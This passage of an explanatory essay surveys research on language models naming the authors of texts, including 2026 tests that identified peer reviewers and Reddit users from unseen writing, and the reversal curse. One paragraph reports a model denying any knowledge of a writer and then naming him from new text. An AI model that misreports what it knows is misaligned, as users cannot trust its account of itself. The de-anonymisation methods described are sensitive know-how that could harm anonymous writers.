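| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both new | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Modelling each family had almost no advantage over classifying directly when the test resembled the training data, but it did better when conditions changed. Ko and colleagues argue that a classifier can rely on any cue that separates the families in its training data, such as a phrase that a later version drops. A model that has to predict every token is less likely to depend on one cue.

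The scoring also limits how much any single token can count. For each token, the family that gives it the highest probability scores 1, however large its lead, and the others score less. Each family's final score is its average over the whole text. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%, so adding up raw log-probabilities can be a poor way to choose an author as well as to calculate odds.

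ATLAS could also identify a fine-tuned model's teacher, meaning the model whose output it was trained on. Ko and colleagues tested six models that other developers had fine-tuned on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini. For each one, ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right teacher. It recognised GPT's influence in two models built on different base models.

### Style embeddings and the problem of topic

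Training a separate model for every candidate becomes impractical with thousands of authors. A style embedding avoids this by using one network to turn any text into a list of numbers. Researchers train the network on groups of texts, using a loss such as

L = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ)) ]

Here x and x⁺ are texts by the same author, the xⱼ are by other authors, s measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as texts by one author move together and texts by different authors move apart. To verify that two texts share an author, one checks whether they are closer than a chosen threshold. The network can do this for writers who weren't in its training data.

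But this loss doesn't require the network to use style. If one blogger writes about fishing and another about divorce, the network can tell them apart by topic. It will appear to recognise authors as long as they keep to their subjects, but if the fishing blogger posts about his divorce, it may classify the post as someone else's. Subject matter probably also identified the journalists in the imitation study.

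One remedy is to include pairs of texts by the same author on different subjects and pairs by different authors on the same subject. A network that relies on topic will get both kinds wrong. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) used a simpler check, with one model for each course and two courses taught by the same instructor. Its neural models confused those two courses more often than a conventional word-sequence model did, which suggests that they responded more to the instructor and less to the subject.

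*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) used the stricter pairing to test chatbots on opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. With equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, GPT-4-turbo recognised 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it called a match were correct. About two-thirds of its answers were therefore right, compared with half for guessing. Baichuan2-turbo called nearly every pair a match, so it found 97% of the same-author pairs, but only 51% of its matches were correct.

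### Putting the samples in the prompt

A general model can also attribute a text to one of several candidates if the prompt includes samples of their writing. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), GPT-4 did this better than older neural classifiers and simple word statistics. Mikros describes another 2024 study, in which Hu and colleagues used a model's probabilities instead of asking it for an answer. Using Llama 3 70B, they identified the authors of film reviews and blogs correctly about 85% of the time, with ten candidates and one sample from each.

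*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of describing the candidate authors. It used blog posts from 2004 and three fairly small open models, Mixtral-8x7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt gave only the candidates' labels, the best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen. Random guessing would be right 33.3% and 6.7% of the time. With ten posts per author, Gemma's scores amount to 13 correct answers out of 30 and 12 out of 150.

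The labels were anonymous identifiers, so even a model that had memorized every blog would have had no way to link the labels to the blogs. The result shows that attribution needs some link between a label and a style, but it reveals little about which authors a model can recognize.

Accuracy improved when Habib and colleagues gave the models one writing sample per author, or another model's description of the author's style based on such a sample. The best method used LISA instead of a chatbot. LISA is an embedding of 768 numbers, each of which estimates whether a statement such as "the author uses simple language" is true of a text. The method ranked the candidates by similarity, then compared the leading ones again on selected features. LISA's features are easier to interpret than those of most embeddings, but some still depend on the text's subject. For example, a negative tone might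 only reflect a sad subject, such as a funeral.

### What a model uses to recognise a novelist

*Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) examined what models rely on when they attribute very short passages. The passages were single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 English novels dated 1839 to 1937, three by each of 27 authors. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned models to name the author of sentences from two of each author's novels, then tested them on other sentences from those two novels and on sentences from the third, which they had kept out of training.

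The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, identified the author of more than half the test sentences, while guessing would be right 3.7% of the time. Both beat a classifier based on word frequencies and a version of Delta. Every method did worse on the withheld novels, so some of what each had learned was specific to particular books. Even on those novels, the two best models did about 6.5 times better than chance.

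Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences from the withheld novels. Removing capital letters or punctuation slightly reduced accuracy. Hiding proper nouns lowered accuracy by about 9% for Llama-3 and about 4% for Flan-T5 XL, so names of characters and places explain only part of the models' success. Shuffling the words and hiding function words reduced accuracy the most. Flan-T5 XL did worse on shuffled sentences than the word-frequency classifier, which ignores word order.

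Hiding function words lowered accuracy in Hicke and Mimno's tests, but hiding the same number of words at random lowered it by about 8% more for Llama-3 and 0.5% more for Flan-T5 XL. The drop from hiding function words therefore doesn't by itself confirm Mosteller and Wallace's choice. For both models, the effect of hiding a particular type of function word depended mostly on how many words were hidden. Some of the loss in these tests may reflect unfamiliar input instead of missing evidence about the author, because the models had never trained on sentences with gaps or scrambled words.

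They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each word contributed to Flan-T5 XL's answers. Rare words, mostly proper nouns, had the highest average scores, while common words had the highest totals because they occur so often. The researchers found these results hard to interpret. They next measured attention, the weight the model gives to each input token as it produces a name. Punctuation made up 16% of the tokens that most distinguished individual authors, and pronouns about 12%. "Her" and "she" stood out for female authors, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" for male ones. Attention shows where a model takes information from, but it doesn't prove that the information decided the answer.

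The last probe examined how authors use words. A network gives the same word different activations in different contexts, so Hicke and Mimno averaged each word's activations across each author's sentences. Flan-T5 XL was more accurate for authors whose usage differed more from the average (a correlation of 0.57 in absolute value) and for those whose test sentences resembled their training sentences (0.66). Hicke and Mimno found no such relationship when models had to identify a novel's genre.

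The activations in this probe came from the original Flan-T5 XL, before fine-tuning. Pretraining had therefore already given the model features that vary from author to author, and fine-tuning may mainly have taught it which combinations go with which name. It did need to learn the names, because when Hicke and Mimno prompted the original model to name each sentence's author without a list of candidates, it was right only once in the entire test set. However, it could pick the right genre from a list of five for 44% of the sentences in a separate collection.

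The original Llama-3 named the right author for 33% of the sentences, and did better with authors who have longer Wikipedia pages. It recognised 88% of the Dickens sentences but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist who is now little read. After fine-tuning, it recognised 62% of the Corelli sentences and 44% of the Dickens ones. It had already recognised all but one of those 134 Dickens sentences before fine-tuning.

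Hicke and Mimno conclude that Llama-3 relies partly on text memorised in pretraining, especially for famous authors, while Flan-T5 XL relies on features of style learned in fine-tuning. Their argument that Llama-3 uses memory assumes that the original model had no profile of each author's style and so could name an author only by remembering the sentence. They can't test that assumption with the novels they used, because all were old enough to be in the pretraining data.

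## How far models can name an author from one text alone

A model that names the author of a sentence from Dickens may simply have memorized the sentence. Testing with a new or unpublished text rules that out, and in April 2026 several writers tested a model on their own drafts.

### Reports from April 2026

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 on 125 words from an unpublished column she had written about a foreign television comedy. She asked who the most likely author was, and Claude named her. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

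Piper points out that this was an easy case, because few people write political columns and she has published many. But Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, when she says her prose was far worse. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to recognise her.

To make sure that Claude wasn't getting her name from her account, Piper used a private mode, repeated the test through Anthropic's programming interface and had a friend run it on his computer. These precautions were sensible, because one reader who tried to repeat the test kept getting the names of writers he had listed in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

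Another reader of The Argument suggested that Claude might favour people known for asking AI models to guess authors. If so, Claude would tend to guess Piper for any text that sounds slightly like her. One of her results fits this. She tested messages that a friend with little public writing had posted in a chat channel, and Claude wrongly guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper. She attributes this to friends picking up one another's habits of style. In her tests, Claude never identified friends who had published little under their own names.

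Other writers repeated the test on a web forum, with mixed results. One reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from content, since the pieces Claude missed had much the same cadence as the writer's public work. When another asked Claude what it knew about him, it answered that it knew nothing, but in a separate chat it named him from two paragraphs he had just written about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly mentioned in public. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence of what its weights store. Training as an assistant may cause such denials by making the model less likely to discuss private people.

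Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because Claude could have seen the passage in training. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a list of links on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, includes several similar reports from 2026.

People are more likely to post a startling success than a failure, so these reports can't show how often a model gets the name right. *Truesight*, an earlier benchmark proposal, had already called such evidence anecdotal. It lists what a proper test should rule out, including facts about the author stated in the text, revealing names, distinctive formatting and memorised writing. It says models are likely to have the ability because inferring the writer helps to predict the next word, which is also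 the reasoning behind the conditioning account.

### A test on 18,677 texts

In November 2026, Desai and colleagues reported a much larger test in which models had to name an author without a list of candidates or outside help. They asked each model for a name, its evidence and its level of confidence. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. The team then took steps that avoided this kind of leak, which Piper had worried about.

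The texts came from six collections. Two contained private peer reviews, whose authors' names had never been public. One of these had 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and the other had 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The remaining four collections contained journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments, all published after 22 September 2026.

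Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model in every collection. On the ICML reviews, it named the right person 55.4% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures allow for small differences in how a name is written. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50.1%. Someone guessing at random from a list of all the reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time.

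| Texts | Number collected | Fable 5.2 named an author |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% |
| Reviews from the Nature journals | 90 | 78% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% |

The percentages for the journal reviews and papers exclude texts that the detector Pangram labels as AI-written. For a paper, naming any one of its authors counts as correct, which makes the task easier. For a Reddit comment, the model must give the username.

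The Nature reviews belong to a larger set of 1,559 from 47 journals, most of them by less prominent researchers. Pangram flagged 770 of these reviews as AI-written, and the models named the right reviewer for only 1 to 4% of those. When Desai and colleagues left out the flagged reviews, Opus's accuracy rose from 15% to 28%.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable named the author of 4 out of 29 stories with fewer than 500 words and 13 out of 30 with more than 4,000. In the private collection, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews and are much shorter. However, all the meta-reviews came from two people, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

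The models are unlikely to have produced these results by recalling the texts themselves. Opus 5.5 came out before any of the public texts appeared. Fable 5.2 came out after the researchers had finished collecting them, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. The ICML reviews were never online, and only one team member, who had helped run the conference, had access to them. This also makes the largest result hard to check independently.

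### How far to trust a confident answer

Fable's confidence was too low on average but still informative. On the public texts its mean confidence was 17%, while 27% of its answers were right. It gave about a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct.

At the 25% threshold, about one name in eight is still wrong, so Desai and colleagues go too far in concluding that one can rely on such answers and be right almost every time. A wrong name could harm someone who had nothing to do with the text. Errors are rarer at higher confidence. Only 0.3% of all Fable's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 0.4% for Opus, 3.3% for Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek, which reported the highest average confidence despite having the lowest accuracy.

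In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%. When its answer changed, it usually went from one wrong name to another.

### Naming the laboratory behind an AI text

Desai and colleagues ran a similar test with AI authors. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces in English. Every model wrote from the same prompts, so a text's subject could not reveal which model wrote it.

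| Model naming the laboratory | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from eight other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because the models name the big laboratories often. When Fable answered "Anthropic" it was right 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI" it was right 39%. Most of these mistakes were on texts from smaller laboratories. Still, it almost never confused the three big laboratories with one another, and it was no better at recognising Claude's writing than at recognising its competitors'.

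Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable named the right model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead, which suggests that it had learned the laboratory's style from earlier models and recognised it in new ones. Opus also recognised the laboratories behind two models released after it.

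Some wrong attributions may reveal how the model that wrote the text was trained. Fable attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, which developed both models. It attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, which would explain the change.

To check whether the detectors were just guessing a familiar name, the researchers compared the texts' common words, punctuation and formatting using Burrows's Delta, a measure of stylistic difference. The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude (correlation 0.85). Many of the wrong answers therefore reflected real similarities in style. Some of the cues had more to do with typing habits than with prose, such as Gemini's mix of curly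 and straight quotation marks.

So a model can recognise an author by style when all the authors write about the same subject. But there are few laboratories, and each has produced a vast amount of text, so this doesn't show that style is enough to pick out one person among millions.

### Style or subject matter?

A model might name the author of a paper just by knowing who works on the subject. To see how far this goes, Desai and colleagues took 34 papers published after Opus 5.5's training cutoff, all of which Pangram labelled as human writing:

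| What Opus received | What it had to name | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Two researchers who work on the problem | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Two researchers who work on the problem | 53% |
| Full text | The author | 76% |

The researchers conclude that the full text is necessary, but they changed the prompt as well as the amount of text. For the keywords and the abstract, they told Opus that they were not asking who wrote the paper. Opus might have done better with an abstract if they had asked for the author. The gap between abstract and full text is also only eight papers, and a full text contains much more than style, since it describes the authors' methods and data and often cites their earlier work.

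Those citations help a lot. Fable named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so most of Fable's correct answers came from reviews without one. AI writing also accounts for some of the gap, since Pangram flagged about half the reviews without self-citations as AI-written but only a fifth of those with them. Excluding the flagged reviews raises Argon's accuracy on reviews without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%.

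Paraphrasing tests the role of style more directly. The researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus and Argon to name the author:

| Texts | Model | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
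| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Opus kept nine-tenths of its accuracy on papers, so it must have relied mostly on their content. It lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy on private reviews, possibly because a review discusses someone else's paper, so its subject is weaker evidence of who wrote it.

The drop in accuracy doesn't measure style exactly, though. Rewritten texts read like AI prose, and the models rarely named the right author for texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the author's habits. A paraphrase can also keep parts of an author's manner, such as the order of the points or the choice of examples.

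### Why a model's explanation proves little

One could also ask the model to explain an attribution. When Fable correctly attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, it cited sentences without subjects, menacing speech without quotation marks and "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his specialist argument about economic growth and his British spelling.

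These explanations sound reasonable, but Piper got some that made no sense. Claude supported its guess about her film review by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with, famously love the film. She doesn't think that's true. In her view, the models pick up habits of prose that people don't notice, then invent deductions to explain their guesses.

An experiment by Desai and colleagues on detecting AI text supports her suspicion. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Opus cited a date as evidence that the text was written before language models existed. The researchers then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of Opus's verdicts changed on either of the two questions it had to answer, no more than when they ran the same test twice, so the reason it had given hardly affected its answers. DeepSeek did depend on the dates, and changed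 30 of its 190 verdicts about whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI.

The team also used Argon with web search to check the factual claims in explanations of 2,000 ICML reviews, and found support for 95.9% of the claims that Argon assessed. But a true claim about a reviewer may have nothing to do with how the model found the name. Fable's correct answers more often mentioned technical reasoning and earlier research, while its wrong ones more often mentioned layout. That content may have led Fable to the right names, or Fable may have produced more detail about the reviewers' work after it had already settled on a name.

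To find which cues a model actually uses, researchers would need to change possible cues and see whether the model's answer changes, as they did with the dates and the paraphrases.

### What the model has to know about the author

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of an author's writing a model was likely to have seen. Fable named 2% of Reddit users with no other activity in that forum over the past year, 13% of those with up to 50 posts and 69% of those with more than 500. For fiction, Desai and colleagues counted ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers. Fable correctly attributed 4% of the stories by writers with no profile there, half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 15 by writers with more than a million.

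Such counts only roughly indicate what is in a model's training data, which the developers keep secret. The researchers therefore asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3, without showing it any of the person's writing. On the ICML reviews, Fable identified the reviewer for none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3.

Opus's familiarity rating predicted success better than the outside measures did. When a Reddit account that Opus identified is paired with one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. It has more recent posts 78% of the time, by the same count. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus identified 17 to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

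Claude denied knowing one writer and then named him, but such exceptions seem to be rare. Opus named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

The evidence from the rating is still only correlational. Prolific writers may have more settled habits, and well-known researchers may write about narrower subjects, which would make both easier to identify regardless of exposure. Feldman's definition of memorisation compares training with and without a given example. The equivalent here would be to train one model with an author's writing and another without it, which no outsider can do with models of this size.

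### What more reasoning can recover

Current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort they put into it. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Their table of accuracy by effort and familiarity gives these results for Fable:

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
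|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The paper's text gives a different result for the slightly familiar accounts, a rise from 8.4% to 44.2%. This matches the 35.8-point gain in the table for paired comparisons, so it probably covers only comments that Fable answered at both settings. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 19 slightly familiar accounts. Opus and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts.

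Extra reasoning made no difference to Fable on very familiar accounts. It may recall those names as directly as it recalls the capital of France. For slightly familiar accounts, the weights seem to hold a link too weak to produce the name immediately. Reasoning lets the model list clues, generate candidates who fit them and compare them. So, as with rare facts, a model that fails to produce the name may still have something about the person stored in its weights.

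### Memory, skill or an estimate of the source

The texts were new, so the model couldn't have matched them with stored copies. It could still have used a stored profile of the author, and the effects of exposure and familiarity are what we would expect if models store profiles of authors whose writing is common in their training data. By the earlier estimate, models have enough capacity to store such a profile.

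A profile may contain facts as well as style. If a model's weights store the names of people who study wellbeing in Britain, the model can narrow down who wrote a review without any information about that person's style. The paraphrase results suggest that both facts and style matter, and that their relative importance varies with the type of text.

The model also needs skill to notice clues in a text it has never seen, such as British spelling or a specialist argument, and to combine them. But skill can't supply a name that the weights don't contain, which explains why even maximum effort achieved so little with unfamiliar accounts. Skill may account for part of Fable's lead over Opus. At low effort, Fable named 88% of the accounts it knew very well and Opus named 76%. However, each model rated for itself how well it knew the accounts, so the two percentages cover different sets of accounts.

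The conditioning account predicted that a model would estimate who is writing. Each word has to supply only a little evidence. Raising one writer in a billion to even odds takes about 21 nats of evidence. A 200-word comment has roughly 270 tokens, so the writer's habits would only have to make each token about 8% more probable. If the subject has already narrowed the field to 3,000 people, 8 nats are enough, or about 3% per token. Real models would need more evidence because their errors are correlated.

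The account also explains some of the wrong answers. If a writer isn't among the sources a model has learned, the model should assign more probability to similar sources that are. When guessing the identity of Piper's friend, Claude named other people in her circle, and the detectors attributed texts by new models to older models from the same laboratory.

This account explains the effect of reasoning less well. If the model estimates the source while reading, that estimate should be available straight away, as it seems to be for very familiar writers. For other writers, the model may have estimated what kind of person is writing but still have to search for the name. The model also needs a stored link from the source to a name. Without one, it could recognise an unfamiliar blogger's style from one post to the next and still fail a test that scores only names.

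### A page from the ninth book

The stories are the closest comparison for the novelist's unpublished ninth book. If more than a million people have rated her books, a general model such as Fable would probably name her without fine-tuning. If she has a few thousand ratings, it might name her about half the time, and if she has no public profile, almost never. Its chances would be lower if it were given only a single page, since most of the stories were longer.

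Paraphrasing a page could show whether a model recognizes a novelist by her wording or by her content. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus, it named the right writer 32 times from the original text and an average of 27.5 times from paraphrases. A novelist's subjects, characters and plots might therefore identify her even without her sentences. To test recognition of her prose alone, researchers would need a new page by her on a subject she had not written about before, along with pages by other novelists on the same subject.

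## Are writing in a style and recognising its author one ability?

If a model can name a novelist from a page of her unpublished book, its weights must hold information about her. The same information might let it write a page like hers. Imitating and recognising would then be one ability, and a test of either would reveal both. Probability theory gives a good reason to expect this, but only for a model that does one of the two tasks perfectly.

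### Why a perfect imitator could recognise

A perfect imitator produces each possible text exactly as often as the author would. It therefore has the correct value of p(text | author), which Bayes' rule turns into the probability that she wrote a given text:

p(author | text) = p(text | author) × p(author) / p(text)

Suppose an unsigned scene opens with dialogue, and either the novelist or one rival wrote it. She opens 60% of her scenes that way, and he opens 20% of his. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wrote it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If he was three times as likely beforehand because he has written three times as many scenes, the probability is (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 50%.

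Suppose the scene also ends mid-conversation, as 30% of her scenes and 10% of his do, regardless of how they open. If she and he were equally likely to be the author before we read the scene, the probability that she wrote it rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 90%.

An imitator needs all these frequencies to write like the two novelists. To attribute a passage to one of them, a program that could read off the frequencies would need to be given only how much each novelist has written. Attribution methods that compare losses under one model per author work this way, although their models imitate the authors imperfectly.

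The argument also runs in the other direction:

p(text | author) = p(author | text) × p(text) / p(author)

Someone with a general model of prose and a perfect recogniser of one novelist's writing could sample pages from the model and keep each one with probability p(author | text). The pages kept would have the same distribution as the novelist's own. If she accounts for one in a million of the model's pages, this takes about a million drafts per page kept. Reinforcement learning with a style score is a faster way to use a recogniser to train an imitator.

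However, filtering drafts with a good recogniser isn't enough to reproduce the novelist's style. If the recogniser only has to tell her work from her rival's, it can be right most of the time by checking for dialogue. It would then accept any scene that opens with someone speaking, even if the scene was otherwise unlike her writing.

### What a model can't report

Bayes' rule lets someone calculate a page's likely author from the probabilities of a model that can imitate authors, but the model may give a different answer when asked. To compare two novelists, a program runs the page through the model once after each name and compares the losses. When someone asks the model who wrote the page, neither name comes before the text, and the model has to produce a name as its next words. Ordinary training doesn't force that answer to agree with the comparison.

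Little direct evidence shows whether models can report such probabilities. The closest is the confidence they state when naming an author. On the public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Opus 5.5 gave 18% of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 76% of those were right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 72% of its answers that much confidence, and only 7% of those were right. Confidence in a name also differs from the probability of a page given that name, so even a model with well-calibrated confidence might have no access to that probability.

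### One clue or all of them

A reader can recognise an author from a few habits, but a convincing imitation has to get many right. If an author has twenty independent habits and an imitator reproduces each one 95% of the time, only 36% of the imitations will have all twenty. A judge who knew the habits could reject the other 64%.

Recognising an author takes much less knowledge than writing in her style. If a habit appears on 90% of her pages and 1% of other people's, finding it on a page multiplies the odds that she wrote that page by 90. Five such habits, if independent, multiply the odds by about six billion, enough to pick her out of a billion writers. A model that had learned only those five habits couldn't write a page in her style. The word "upon" helped Mosteller and Wallace separate Hamilton's essays from Madison's, but it would be little help in forging an essay by Hamilton.

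Whether imitation is harder than recognition depends partly on who judges the imitation. In the literary study, general readers were easier to satisfy than trained writers.

### The reversal curse

A model may also learn an association in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Some facts always put the name first and others always put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders:

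| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model's probabilities had not changed in the reverse direction either. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. This violates Bayes' rule badly. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model gives a description a probability of 50% after the right name and 0.1% after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the description should then give the right name a probability of about 95%, compared with 3% for a random guess.

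Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and families, and added facts that appeared in both orders, but nothing helped. A model could still reverse a fact that was in its prompt. The problem should therefore affect only attribution from the weights, not attribution from writing samples in the prompt.

A similar gap appears in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to discuss private people, but Llama-1 models without any assistant training showed the same gap.

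Later work has mostly looked for the cause and a remedy. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact when they reversed the rest, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to word order rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the recipe for the training data and raised a one-billion-weight model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to 50%.

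*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such training has to include examples in which the model supplies the first item of a fact from the rest. With versions of fill-in-the-blank training that included these examples, reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities reached 86% for one model and 45% for another. Both figures fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the first item.

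Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse, and a linear probe found no distinctive step leading from one to the other. The probe would have missed a more complicated link, so one could still exist.

Newer models also have trouble with reverse questions, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the gap between forward and reverse questions disappeared when models could choose the answer from a list. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

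### Names above and below the text

A newspaper usually prints a columnist's name above her column. A model trained on the page in that order learns to predict her prose from her name, which is what imitation requires. A letter has the writer's name at the bottom, so the model learns to predict the name from the prose. If the reversal curse applies to authors, a model should be able to imitate a columnist whose name only ever appears above her work, but be unable to name her from her prose.

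This is an inference, since the experiments used short facts, not bylines. A columnist's name appears with hundreds of columns instead of one sentence, and other people quote her and name her afterwards. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that swapping two terms doesn't always produce a valid reverse question. If a columnist wrote a page, that page is by her, but if she writes short, dry sentences, a page of such sentences isn't necessarily hers.

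Reddit displays usernames above comments, yet Fable 5.2 could name many active users from a new comment, which requires going from comment to name. Other people's replies may have supplied examples in that order by mentioning a username after the user's comment. Reasoning could also help, because the model can think of a particular user and then check whether that user would write such a comment. This fits the large benefit of reasoning for slightly familiar accounts, but it doesn't explain why Fable named very familiar ones just as well with little reasoning.

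### Imitating Reddit users

Desai and colleagues tested both abilities on the same people. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, along with the forum each one used, and asked for two comments in each user's style. Then they gave Opus the imitations and asked who wrote them. They counted an imitation as successful if Opus named the intended account for at least one of the two comments:

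| Opus's familiarity with the account | Opus could name the account from real comments | Opus could not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

The researchers conclude that a model uses the same knowledge to recognise a writer and to imitate them. The figures seem to support this. Overall, the imitations succeeded for 40% of the accounts that Opus could recognise and 2% of the others. Being familiar with an account helped very little if Opus could not recognise it.

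But the same model wrote and judged the comments, so most of the right-hand column is uninformative. If Opus can't name an account from the user's real comments, it probably can't name it from a perfect imitation either, so the success rate in that column would be close to zero however well Opus wrote.

The 45% is hard to interpret for a different reason. Opus may have put into each comment something it associates with the username, such as a favourite programming language, and then used the same association to identify the user. Someone who knows the user might think the comment sounds nothing like him. Desai and colleagues note that they tested only whether a model attributes the imitation to the user, not whether a human reader would.

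The failures in the top left cell are more revealing. Opus could name 166 accounts from their real comments, but for 92 of them it recognised neither of its own imitations, so the imitations probably lacked something that the real comments had. This is evidence that Opus recognises authors better than it imitates them, although with only two attempts per account, chance could have affected the results a lot.

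Using a different model as the judge would remove some of these problems. The test also needs ordinary comments by Opus on the same subjects, with no username in the request. If the judge also named the user from those comments, it was identifying him by the subject.

### A columnist and his imitators

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, describes a similar comparison with human judges. He gave Claude Opus 4.7 about 500 words of an unpublished essay on the *Iliad*, a subject he had never published on, and it named him as the author. He then wrote two short political articles and had Claude and ChatGPT write their own versions of each. His prompts named him and set out the arguments to make, but included no samples of his prose. He asked his followers on X and Substack which of the three versions was really his:

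| Article | Responses | Chose Hanania's | Chose Claude's | Chose ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Senate candidate in Maine | 613 | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| Housing and economic reform | 592 | 47% | 38% | 16% |

A reader guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Among readers who chose either Hanania's version or Claude's, 79% picked Hanania's for the first article and 55% for the second. Claude recognised him from a single passage, but its first imitation was poor and its second nearly passed for his.

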